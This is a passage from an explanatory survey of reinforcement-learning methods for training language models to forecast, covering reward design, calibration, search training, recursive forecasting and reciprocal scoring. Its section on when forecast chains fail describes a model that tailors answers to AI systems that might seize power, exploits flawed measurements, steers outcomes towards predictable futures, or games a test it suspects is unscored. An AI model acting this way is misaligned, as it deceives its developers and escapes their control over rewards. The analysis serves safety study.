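Training therefore pushes forecasts that were already correct from 80% towards 94%. The target's odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecasts, so the first target has odds of 4 × 4 = 16. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the next target has odds of 4 × 16 = 64, or 98.5%. If the true chance is 20%, correct forecasts are pushed down towards 6% and then 1.5%. Training leaves correct forecasts unchanged only when the true chance is exactly 50%.

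Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score doesn't help. For tightly clustered forecasts, any smooth proper scoring rule gives the same ratio between the two spreads, because honest reporting is optimal only if that ratio holds. With more than two possible outcomes, the effect depends on the spreads and can flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes instead of making the forecasts more extreme. The proof covers a single update with the evidence held fixed, so it doesn't establish where a whole training run will end.

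*AlphaBet*'s experiments support the theory. The paper trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without dividing by the spread. Many of the test questions had several possible outcomes, so the Brier score was the sum of squared errors over all of them and ran from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). With a logarithmic reward, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. The models did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the decline.

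Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues and most later teams fix this by leaving out the division, a change often called Dr. GRPO. The fix matters especially for strategic advice, where an official may need to know whether a risk is 80% or 98% before choosing an expensive precaution.

### Choosing the reward

For a yes-or-no question, the model only has to give a probability, and the Brier score works well as a reward. For an open-ended question, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, the model has to give an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for open-ended questions while developing their model, OpenForecaster.

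Rewarding accuracy alone does not train a model to report calibrated probabilities. The model trained this way became so poorly calibrated that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

Their second reward was a version of the Brier score. If the answer is right and the model gave it probability q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the reward is −q². This led the model to answer "Unknown", with a probability near zero, on about 40% of questions. The arithmetic explains why. If the best available guess has a chance c of being right and the model reports q = c, the expected reward is

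c × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − c) × c² = c².

A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" earns zero. The difference is so small that training barely encourages the model to look for a plausible name.

The third reward adds one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess 21-fold, to c + c² = 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so honest probabilities still maximize the expected reward. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved without worsening the Brier score. This seems valuable for strategic work, because an adviser has to name unlikely developments to warn anyone about them.

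The final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions from May to August 2025. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final model was trained on both kinds.

For yes-or-no questions, the choice among proper scoring rules matters less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, compares five of them as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B. Each run had the same 7,076 training questions, with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and 200 training steps. The results on 965 other questions were:

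| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. The spherical score is another standard proper scoring rule. Of the two Beta rules, Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors around 50%.

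Training with any of the five rewards improved on the untrained model, and the Brier and logarithmic rewards gave almost the same results. Each figure in the table comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because only 27% of the training questions resolved yes. Most good forecasts were therefore well below 50%, where this rule barely distinguishes between them.

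The choice between Brier and logarithmic rewards could matter more for rare disasters. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and the model forecasts 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this error adds one hundredth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 59% for an event with a true chance of 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the two errors add about the same amount. But the logarithmic score penalizes confident wrong forecasts so heavily that a few can dominate a training update.

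To keep the penalty finite, developers usually set a minimum probability for the scorer to use, often 0.1%. A model trained this way gains nothing from distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. *AlphaBet* shows that such a limit can make the score improper, because a forecast of zero scores better than the true probability when an event's chance is below 0.1%. Developers interested in catastrophes would do better to ask about more common warning signs than to rely on the reward to teach very small probabilities.

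### How much of the gain is calibration

*Future-as-Label* reports some of the largest improvements. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a logarithmic reward, sampling four answers to each of 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. The median of seven answers from the model before this training scored 0.239, so sampling more answers can't explain the gain.

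However, the untrained model was a weak starting point. Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The untrained model's calibration error was 0.2175, so its probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Shifting each group of forecasts by that group's average error would have reduced the Brier score by at least 0.047, the square of the calibration error. That is about 70% of the 0.068 reduction that training achieved, and it requires no better understanding of any event.

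A real recalibration would do somewhat worse because it would have to estimate the errors from other questions, but it would take far less compute than reinforcement learning. The study doesn't include a recalibrated version of the untrained model, so it can't show how much training added beyond recalibration.

In the comparison of scoring rules, too, recalibrating the untrained GPT-OSS-120B could have provided more than half of the improvement from Brier training, by the same calculation. Ranking accuracy is a better sign of whether a model has learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because raising or lowering all the probabilities by a common rule can't improve it. Brier training raised it modestly, from 0.725 to 0.751.

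Better calibration is still useful. An official deciding whether to prepare for a narrow gap between open and closed models would make worse choices if the forecasting model's estimate were 95% when it should have been 70%. But a model can learn to be less confident without learning what drives the gap.

### Training the search as well

In most of these studies, the developer collects the evidence before training starts, so the model never learns to find it, which is often the hardest part of forecasting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* gave models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions or a set of news summaries. *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, goes further by training a model to search a news archive, read full articles and run calculations before it forecasts.

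The archive returns only articles dated on or before the forecast date. During training, the model answers each question 16 times, and both its searches and its interpretation of the results can differ between attempts. If an attempt's final forecast scores better than the average of the 16, the update reinforces every token the model wrote in that attempt, including its search queries. The update excludes the article text because the model didn't write it.

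The training set contains 1,028 Polymarket events, and the model forecasts each one on several dates before it resolves, which gives 3,965 tasks. On 230 later events, from March to May 2026, training reduced GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Its top choice was right on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6% before training. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

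Forecasting at several dates accounted for much of this. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The benefit was largest for the earliest forecasts, at 0.072 when the event was more than 14 days away, compared with 0.017 when it was within three days. That is encouraging for longer horizons, but the typical test forecast was only six days ahead.

Giving the model a notebook to carry from one date to the next made its results slightly worse. The reward for each date covered only that date's forecast, so the model got no credit for writing notes that improved later forecasts. Training a strategic adviser to follow an issue for years would need some way to assign that credit.

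*AlphaBet* also separates the value of better searching from the value of better judgment. Its researchers saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then gave both collections to several models that couldn't search for themselves. These are their Brier scores:

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
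| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model, including two from other companies, did better with the articles found after training, so the search had improved regardless of which model read the articles. But the improvement was only 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and with no articles it still led by 0.036. Training had taught the model better default probabilities for this kind of question, along with some skill at using evidence.

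Default probabilities learned from Polymarket could be a poor guide elsewhere. The base rate for an event in a one-week market is of little use for forecasting a five-year change in export controls. Skill at finding and weighing evidence seems more likely to transfer, and it accounts for about half of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628.

Searching during training also takes a lot of computation. A run of 120 steps took about 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 chips. Yet a model trained on fixed evidence may not learn to search on its own. *AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, and the model's tool calls fell from 12.4 to 8.3 per forecast. Its Brier score on Polymarket events got worse, rising from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on FutureX. However, *AlphaBet* was reproducing a rival method, and it had to convert the model's single answer and probability into a full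 set of probabilities, which may have hurt the model's score.

### Trained models, general models and the crowd

Models trained on forecast outcomes can now match much larger general ones at forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports one of the strongest results. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with a Brier reward, after finding that a logarithmic reward made training less stable. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and combines them into a distribution over time, which gives the probability for any deadline.

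On questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The scale is based on the logarithmic score, with 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. The improvement is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had resolved yes, and answering 18.8% to every question would have scored 22.3.

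The training dates are a reason for caution. The questions span August 2024 to December 2025, from eight months before the tournament to six months after it. Even if no question appeared in both sets, the model could have learned from later outcomes how events in the second quarter of 2025 turned out. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their Polymarket study by testing only on forecasts made after every training question had resolved.

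Good research also mattered more than training. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only three points, and the trained model never scored as high as the untrained model did with the tools. The trained model was most useful in combination with others because its errors differed from theirs. The best set of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

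General models are already competitive with skilled people in some tournaments. According to Thinking Machines, Mantic's system beat the community forecast and most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, using models with no forecasting-specific training. This is the company's own account of one tournament, but the result fits a steady rise in the scores of the five best AI entrants since the summer of 2024.

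Prediction markets have been harder to beat. In *AlphaBet*'s tests from March to May 2026, every model trailed the Polymarket crowd. Before forecasting training, GLM-4.5-Air gave the actual outcome about half the probability that the crowd did, on a logarithmic average. Training raised this to about two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no forecasting-specific training, did slightly better, at about 70%. The models could read only an archive of English-language news, while traders could use anything they knew, so some of the gap is due to the models' poorer information rather than their judgment.

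A forecaster can also be less accurate than a market and still add information to it. In the Polymarket study's trading simulation, the trained model earned $52 by betting one share on each question, compared with $39 for o1, although the market's forecasts were much more accurate than either model's. The trained model profited because some of its disagreements with the market price were justified. The simulation allowed only one cent per share for fees and price movements, so real profits could have been smaller.

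Scores from different studies can't be combined into one ranking because each study uses different questions, forecast dates and evidence. Xu and colleagues declined to build such a ranking for their survey after an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that some had left out details of the software around the model. None of the eight papers on agents reported what the forecasts cost to produce.

General models are also improving quickly enough to overtake those trained to forecast. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.612 when it read the articles found by the trained GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 0.628. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but GPT-5.6 Terra had none of *AlphaBet*'s training. Developers have mostly tested forecast training on models that began behind the leading ones. Mantic plans to train larger models next, which would help show whether the training still adds much to a model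 that already forecasts well.

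## Rewarding a forecast before its question resolves

Outcome-based training can't reward a forecast about 2031 until early 2032. To reward it sooner, developers have to judge it by something available earlier: the model's own later forecast, the results on indicators, another group's forecast, or a grader's opinion of the reasoning.

### A chain of forecasts

In April 2026, Arun proposed recursive forecasting, which asks a model to predict its own next forecast instead of a distant event. The example is a presidential election on 7 November 2032:

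1. On 7 August, the developer asks the model what it will predict on 7 September about the forecast it will give on 7 October.
2. On 7 September, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 7 October, and rewards the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On 7 October, the developer asks who will win, and uses the answer to reward the September one.
4. On 7 November, the developer uses the election result to reward the October forecast.

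Each forecast is rewarded within about a month, because Arun is concerned with a model that can forecast well but cares only about doing well on measures that arrive soon after it answers. Such a model has no reason to try hard on a three-month forecast that a grader will judge the same day. In the chain, it has a reason to be accurate in October, when the result is only a month away. In September, its best prediction of the October forecast is therefore its best estimate of the result, and the same reasoning applies in August. Arun would explain this to the model. The scheme wouldn't help with a model that mainly wants to please the user.

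The official's question needs a longer chain. Suppose a model forecasts every February whether open-weight models will trail closed ones by six months or less at the end of 2031, and the answer becomes known in February 2032. The model starts at 0.40. By February 2028 it knows that the leading open developers are still publishing models close to their best, which raises its forecast to 0.55. With invented figures for the later years, the chain might look like this:

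| Forecast made in | Forecast | Compared with | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2027 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.0225 |
| February 2028 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| February 2029 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.0144 |
| February 2030 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.0324 |
| February 2031 | 0.80 | 1 (the outcome) | 0.0400 |

The first reward arrives four years before the outcome. With monthly steps, the first reward would arrive in March 2027, but the chain would have 60 steps instead of five.

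The first forecast that earns the highest expected reward depends on how the developer measures its distance from the next one. As of February 2027, the next forecast has a 60% chance of being 0.55 and a 40% chance of being 0.175. Reporting the average, 0.40, minimizes the expected squared error. If the developer used the absolute difference instead, the model would do best by reporting 0.55, the more likely value, which is 15 percentage points too high.

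Each forecast should also be scored only against the next one. If the 2028 forecast were rewarded both for matching the 2027 forecast and for predicting the 2029 one, the highest-scoring forecast after the good news would be 0.475, halfway between the 2027 forecast of 0.40 and the expected 2029 forecast of 0.55. The model would learn to underreact to news because doing so would improve the scores of its earlier forecasts.

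### Temporal difference learning

Reinforcement learning has used later estimates to train earlier ones for decades, in a family of methods called temporal difference (TD) learning. A program learning a long game, for example, can adjust its estimate of a position after the next move instead of waiting for the end. The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated future reward from the current situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received between them. The parameter γ sets the weight of later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error.

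In the open-weight chain, V(s) is the first forecast, 0.40, and V(s′) is the second, 0.55. No part of the outcome is known yet, so r is 0. Later results count in full, so γ is 1. If α is 0.1, the update is

0.40 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.55 − 0.40) = 0.415.

At the last step, the outcome replaces the next forecast and moves 0.80 to 0.82. A language model doesn't store a separate number for every situation, so a developer would have to apply the rule indirectly. With GRPO, for example, the model could write several forecasts for February 2027, and training would reinforce the reasoning behind those closest to 0.55.

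The main advantage of using the next forecast as the target is that it is less noisy than the outcome. If the publishing question is the only news in the first year, the expected squared difference between 0.40 and the next forecast is 0.034, compared with 0.24 between 0.40 and the outcome. But the next forecast may be wrong, in which case the update moves the earlier forecast toward the same mistake.

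Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, had already suggested training on later forecasts. Their example is a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by June 2024. A market price from February would reflect the tests since December, so it could serve as a training label before anyone knew the result. In their simulations, such a price was sometimes a better label than either the December price or the outcome, particularly when the model had only a moderate number of similar events to learn from. For questions without a market, they suggest using the model's own later forecast, but warn that an inaccurate model will produce noisy labels.

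TD learning makes a program better at estimating, but Arun mainly intends recursive forecasting to get honest effort from a model that can already forecast. Arun therefore hopes the method will work fairly well even before any training, but reports no experiment.

### Why honest forecasts shouldn't drift

If the official expected to give 0.45 next year on average, the evidence behind that expectation would already justify 0.45 today. An honest forecast therefore equals the average of the forecasts that might follow it:

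p(now) = E[p(next), given what is known now].

The forecast will change as news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the average change.

A reader of *Higher-order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed "chained" forecasts for events as distant as 2050, each one predicting the following year's forecast. Another reader replied that ordinary markets should already work this way, because anyone who expects a price to rise next week can buy now and sell then. The second reader added that a chain wouldn't help in a market with few traders, because nobody has a strong reason to expect the next forecast to match the true probability. Recursive forecasting has the same weakness if the model assigns a low probability to its later forecasts being accurate.

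A forecast can fall most of the time without drifting. In the earlier example, an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and so a 41% chance of happening within five years. If it doesn't happen in the first year, the chance that it happens in the remaining four is 34%. Over the first year, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling by 6.6 points and a 10% chance of rising by 59 points because the event happens, so the average change is zero. Anyone who looked only at questions that were still open would see a steady decline and wrongly conclude that the forecasts had been too high.

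With many chains, a developer could test for drift in several ways:

- Average the changes at each step, including those on questions that have resolved. The average should be close to zero.
- Check whether one change predicts the next. If rises tend to be followed by falls, the model is overreacting to news. If they tend to be followed by more rises, it is reacting too slowly.
- Add up the squared changes along each chain, including the last one to the outcome. For chains that start at 0.40, the total should average 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. (The total in the table is 0.11, but a single chain can easily differ that much from the average.)

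Passing all three tests doesn't show that a model is informative. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a model that answers 40% to every question at every date will pass, because its whole error comes at the last step.

### How bias builds up

Small biases can add up along a chain. Arun's example is a model that gains a little from leaning in one direction, in addition to its reward for accuracy. Say it leans towards yes and gains 0.04 × p from reporting p. If it expects the next forecast to average x, it will choose p to maximise

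−(p − x)² + 0.04p,

which gives p = x + 0.02.

With a true chance of 0.40 and twelve steps, the last forecast is 0.42. The one before it has 0.42 as its target and comes out at 0.44, and so on back to the first, which is 0.64, for a total error of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. If the developer had asked the same model directly about the outcome, with the same kind of reward, its forecast would have been off by only 0.02.

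Arun notes that under a logarithmic reward, the bias compounds exponentially instead of linearly. This can be less harmful for rare events over a short chain. If the bias is strong enough to raise a 40% forecast to 42% in one step, twelve steps again raise it to about 64%, but they raise a 1% forecast to only 2.7%, compared with 25% under the Brier reward.

Errors don't always compound. If a model knows too little about AI companies to forecast the gap well, its ignorance affects the last forecast, and the earlier ones carry the same error without adding to it. The danger is a bias that the model adds again at each step, or expects its later forecasts to add.

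Arun replies that training penalises this kind of bias. Each step produces a visible error, since the next forecast is on average 0.02 lower than the model predicted, and a longer chain gives training more chances to correct the bias. How well this works depends on how strong the bias is and how efficient the training is.

But the penalty is small. An error of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the expected squared error, so the twelve steps add 0.0048. Scoring the first forecast directly against the outcome would add 0.24² = 0.0576, twelve times as much.

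However, the chain lets the developer detect the bias sooner. In a one-year chain whose uncertainty shrinks evenly, ordinary news moves the forecast by about 0.14 a month. With about 200 independent questions, a drift of 0.02 a month would reach twice its standard error after one month. Comparing the first forecasts with the outcomes would reveal the same drift with only about 17 questions, but would take a year.

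### What holds the chain in place

The drift tests catch only errors that change from one step to the next. A model whose forecasts are all 24 points too high shows no drift, and its rewards are as good as those of a model without this bias until the outcome is known. Arun accepts that the final comparison with the outcome is essential, because without it the model could give arbitrary forecasts as long as they agreed with one another. The official's chain has no such comparison before February 2032.

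Until then, the rewards can even favour the worse forecaster. The adviser from the earlier example also starts at 0.40 but thinks publishing matters less, and would move only to 0.45 after a yes and 0.325 after a no. Because these moves are smaller, the adviser's expected squared error in the first year is 0.004, compared with 0.034 for the official. Even if the official is right about publishing, a developer choosing between two such models in 2028 by their rewards would pick the one whose forecast had moved less in response to the news. Adding up the errors along the chain once the outcome is known wouldn't correct this. The adviser's total would still be lower, averaging 0.225 compared with the official's 0.24 if no other news arrived in the meantime. To find the better forecaster, the developer would have to score the forecasts made after the news directly against the outcome. The official's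 expected squared error on those is 0.206, compared with 0.221 for the adviser.

A developer can build a complete chain of forecasts from a question that has already resolved. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* includes a question, with a forecast date of 15 January 2026, on whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March that it was ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. A developer could ask a model the same question again with news up to 1 February, then with news up to 15 February, and run the whole chain in an afternoon.

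But when the outcome is already known, the developer can score every forecast against it, as *AlphaBet* does with forecasts from several dates. The chain's only advantage is then a less noisy target, and it risks passing errors in later forecasts back to earlier ones. Completed chains seem more useful for testing step-by-step rewards. The developer could train one model on those rewards, with the outcomes hidden, and another on the outcomes, then compare their first forecasts on new questions.

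The chains also can't be very long, because they have to start after the model's training cutoff. Lee and colleagues suggest adding questions about older events that the model recalls poorly, such as how two obscure quantities compared. That might produce five-year chains, but a model that has forgotten the answer may still remember much of what happened during those years.

Training on completed chains could therefore teach a model to update honestly and could remove biases that appear at every step. It can't correct a mistaken belief about 2031 that affects every forecast in the live chain, such as the belief that open developers will always find funding.

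### When the chain can fail

Arun lists several conditions for relying on the scheme, including that developers can trust the final measurement and still control the rewards when it arrives. A model asked whether AI systems will seize power might reason that those systems would control its reward afterwards, and give whatever answer it expected them to reward. Arun suggests using the scheme mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. For example, models could forecast early signs, such as the first failures of the safeguards that keep AI systems under control. These signs have to come early enough for developers to train on them, because the last forecast in the chain also needs a reward that developers control.

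Measurement tampering is a related problem. In the classic example, a thief steals a diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the security camera. A forecaster can exploit a poor measurement without tampering with it. In Arun's example, developers ask which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers didn't intend. They measure success on models they have deliberately made misaligned. A forecaster gets the highest reward by recommending the technique that does best on those models, even if it misses misalignment that arises on its own.

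The official's question depends on Epoch AI's index in the same way. If open developers tune their models to the benchmarks in the index, the measured gap could shrink even if the real gap doesn't. A chain that ended with the index would then train the model to accurately forecast a misleading number. Using private benchmarks for the final measurement would reduce this risk.

Forecasts must also have little effect on the outcome. Suppose the model publishes its probability that the gap will be narrow, and investors act on it. If the probability is above 50%, they fund open developers and the true chance of a narrow gap becomes 90%. Otherwise they hold back and it becomes 30%. Forecasts of 90% and 30% would both be calibrated, but the first has a better expected Brier score (0.09) than the second (0.21). The reward therefore encourages the model to bring about the more predictable future,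 whether or not that future is desirable.

This can happen with any scored forecast, but Arun says it is much harder to handle if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts. Limiting the AI to forecasting would make it less useful. Arun also mentions asking what would happen in a world without the forecaster, or building a model that ignores how its forecasts affect other people. Both approaches have problems and would need adapting to a chain. Keeping the forecasts secret until the question resolves would remove most of the effect, but would prevent the official from using them.

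Developers also should not train another system to raise the forecast. Training an adviser to propose policies that the forecaster rates highly would strongly reward policies that look successful on the final measurement, including ones that interfere with it. The official can safely ask for a forecast about each of a few proposed laws, but searching millions of possible laws for the highest forecast would be far more likely to select one that scores well because of a flaw in the measurement.

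Finally, the model has to believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it suspects that the question is only a test and that no later comparison will affect its training, it may go back to giving answers that look good immediately. Arun thinks developers therefore need a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems, though the scheme might work almost as well if the model expected a reward only some of the time. This belief is hard to justify for a five-year chain, because by 2032 the company may have replaced the model, changed the training method or closed.

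### Scoring only the indicators

Developers can leave the 2031 forecast unrewarded and reward only forecasts on indicators chosen for their bearing on it. These rewards come from real outcomes, so their accuracy doesn't depend on anyone learning the long-term answer. But they don't score the links between the indicators and the long-term outcome.

Forecasters' track records on near-term questions may not favour either side of a long-term dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

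Recursive forecasting does not fill this gap before the outcome is known, because it rewards the model only for predicting how its own view will change. The forecast for February 2028 combines the publishing result with a view of what it means for 2031, but the reward gives no evidence that 0.55 is a better response to the news than 0.45.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If both teams try to find the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same. Scores can be calculated as soon as both teams have submitted their forecasts.

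Forecasters can agree without making an effort, as Karger and colleagues show with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. All three might give zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends on matching, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so all three outcomes are stable. Only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works carefully, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

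Forecasters also have a reason to ignore private information. Someone who finds an important article in a rarely translated language does better to leave it out of their forecast if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

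They tested the method in June 2021 on questions that resolved within a month, asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. Compared with the random-prize group's average error, the typical error was 0.53 standard deviations lower with accuracy prizes, 0.52 lower with matching prizes and 0.34 lower with random prizes. On a secondary measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

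A second study applied the method to questions that nobody can resolve. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies or combinations of policies would save if the government adopted it immediately. Specifying immediate adoption avoids confusing a policy's effect with the effect of the crisis that led to it. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always given their true beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

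The teams agreed closely on the policies, but the forecasters underestimated deaths in both 2020 and 2021. In August 2020, their median forecast was 280,000 American deaths that year and about 110,000 in 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more had died in 2021 by late September. The policy rankings could still have been right, and later research supports parts of them, but no one could have told from the teams' agreement that the forecast totals were too low.

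In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. They predict, but do not show, that the accuracy of reciprocal forecasts will decline more slowly as horizons grow, because people who will soon be scored tend to be more careful. They also acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share the same misconceptions.

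This would be a serious problem for language models. Two copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so they could predict each other very well without knowing much about 2031. A panel of people or of models from other companies would be more independent, but would limit what the model could gain from being better informed. If the panel's median is 0.40 and the model has good reasons for 0.55, its best report is still 0.40. Without the eventual outcome as a check, reciprocal scoring rewards the model for predicting what the panel believes. That could bring a weak model up to the panel's level, but would not reward it for surpassing the panel.

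### Grading the reasoning

A developer can also reward the way the model reaches its forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* uses a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, to grade reasoning without reference to the outcome. The forecasting model divides its research into segments. At the end of each one, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities, then clears the raw search results from its context. Another language model grades each segment on five aspects:

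- whether the searches look for information that could affect the forecast
- how carefully the model checks its evidence
- whether it separates facts from assumptions and considers competing scenarios
- whether its probabilities have a sound basis
- whether its summary is faithful to what it found

Each aspect has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward, between 0 and 1, is the average share of available points earned. If a segment contains a serious fault, such as an invented fact or a leaked outcome, its reward is −1 however good the rest is.

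The case for this approach rests partly on an analysis of 150 attempts by leading AI agents to forecast 30 Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. The study concludes that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning. But the errors may instead have made little difference to the forecasts, in which case removing them wouldn't improve accuracy much. It is hard to tell which explanation is right with only 30 questions.

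The trained models do support the rubric to some extent. The study first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to write the summaries, then trained it on rubric rewards with GRPO or with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| Model | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before rubric training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
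| Rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.134 |

The benefit depended on the set-up. When the researchers graded each attempt as a whole instead of grading each segment, PPO training barely changed the ForecastBench score and lowered the share of correct predictions on Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%. GRPO still helped. These versions also lacked the preliminary training in writing summaries, so the difference isn't due to the grading alone. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it doesn't show what the rubric adds or loses relative to that training.

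If the long-term question never resolves, a rubric rewards whatever the judge scores as good reasoning. This resembles the problem with Requiem, Arun's imagined model whose long-range forecasts were more polished than accurate. A detailed rubric is harder to satisfy with polish, especially when an invented fact reduces the reward to zero. But a model could still learn to mention competing scenarios and base rates (how often similar events have happened) because the judge rewards them, without weighing them well.

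The study proves that grading each segment makes training less noisy without changing its average direction, provided the rubric is calibrated. A rubric is calibrated if each segment's grade matches the average reward its forecast would eventually earn, as a good estimate does in TD learning. Developers can check the rubric's calibration on questions that resolve within months and drop the criteria that don't correlate with accurate forecasts. For questions about 2031, they would have to assume that the same habits of reasoning still help. Over five years, though, checking the latest news may matter less, and understanding what would make a developer stop publishing may matter more.

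## Whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy in people

People have made scored forecasts at both short and long range, so their records offer some evidence on whether skill carries over to longer horizons. They bear on three questions:

- Does accuracy fall as the horizon grows?
- Do the people who forecast best at short horizons also forecast best at long ones?
- Is a good short-term record a reason to trust someone's beliefs about the distant future?

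An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to find out how much a grantmaker should rely on its own long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple rule either, so a long list of correct forecasts might only mean that the questions were easy.

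Forecasting websites record probabilities and dates, but in their data, surprisingly, a forecast's horizon seems to make almost no difference to its accuracy. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, with horizons from a day to ten years. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead even had a better average score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162).

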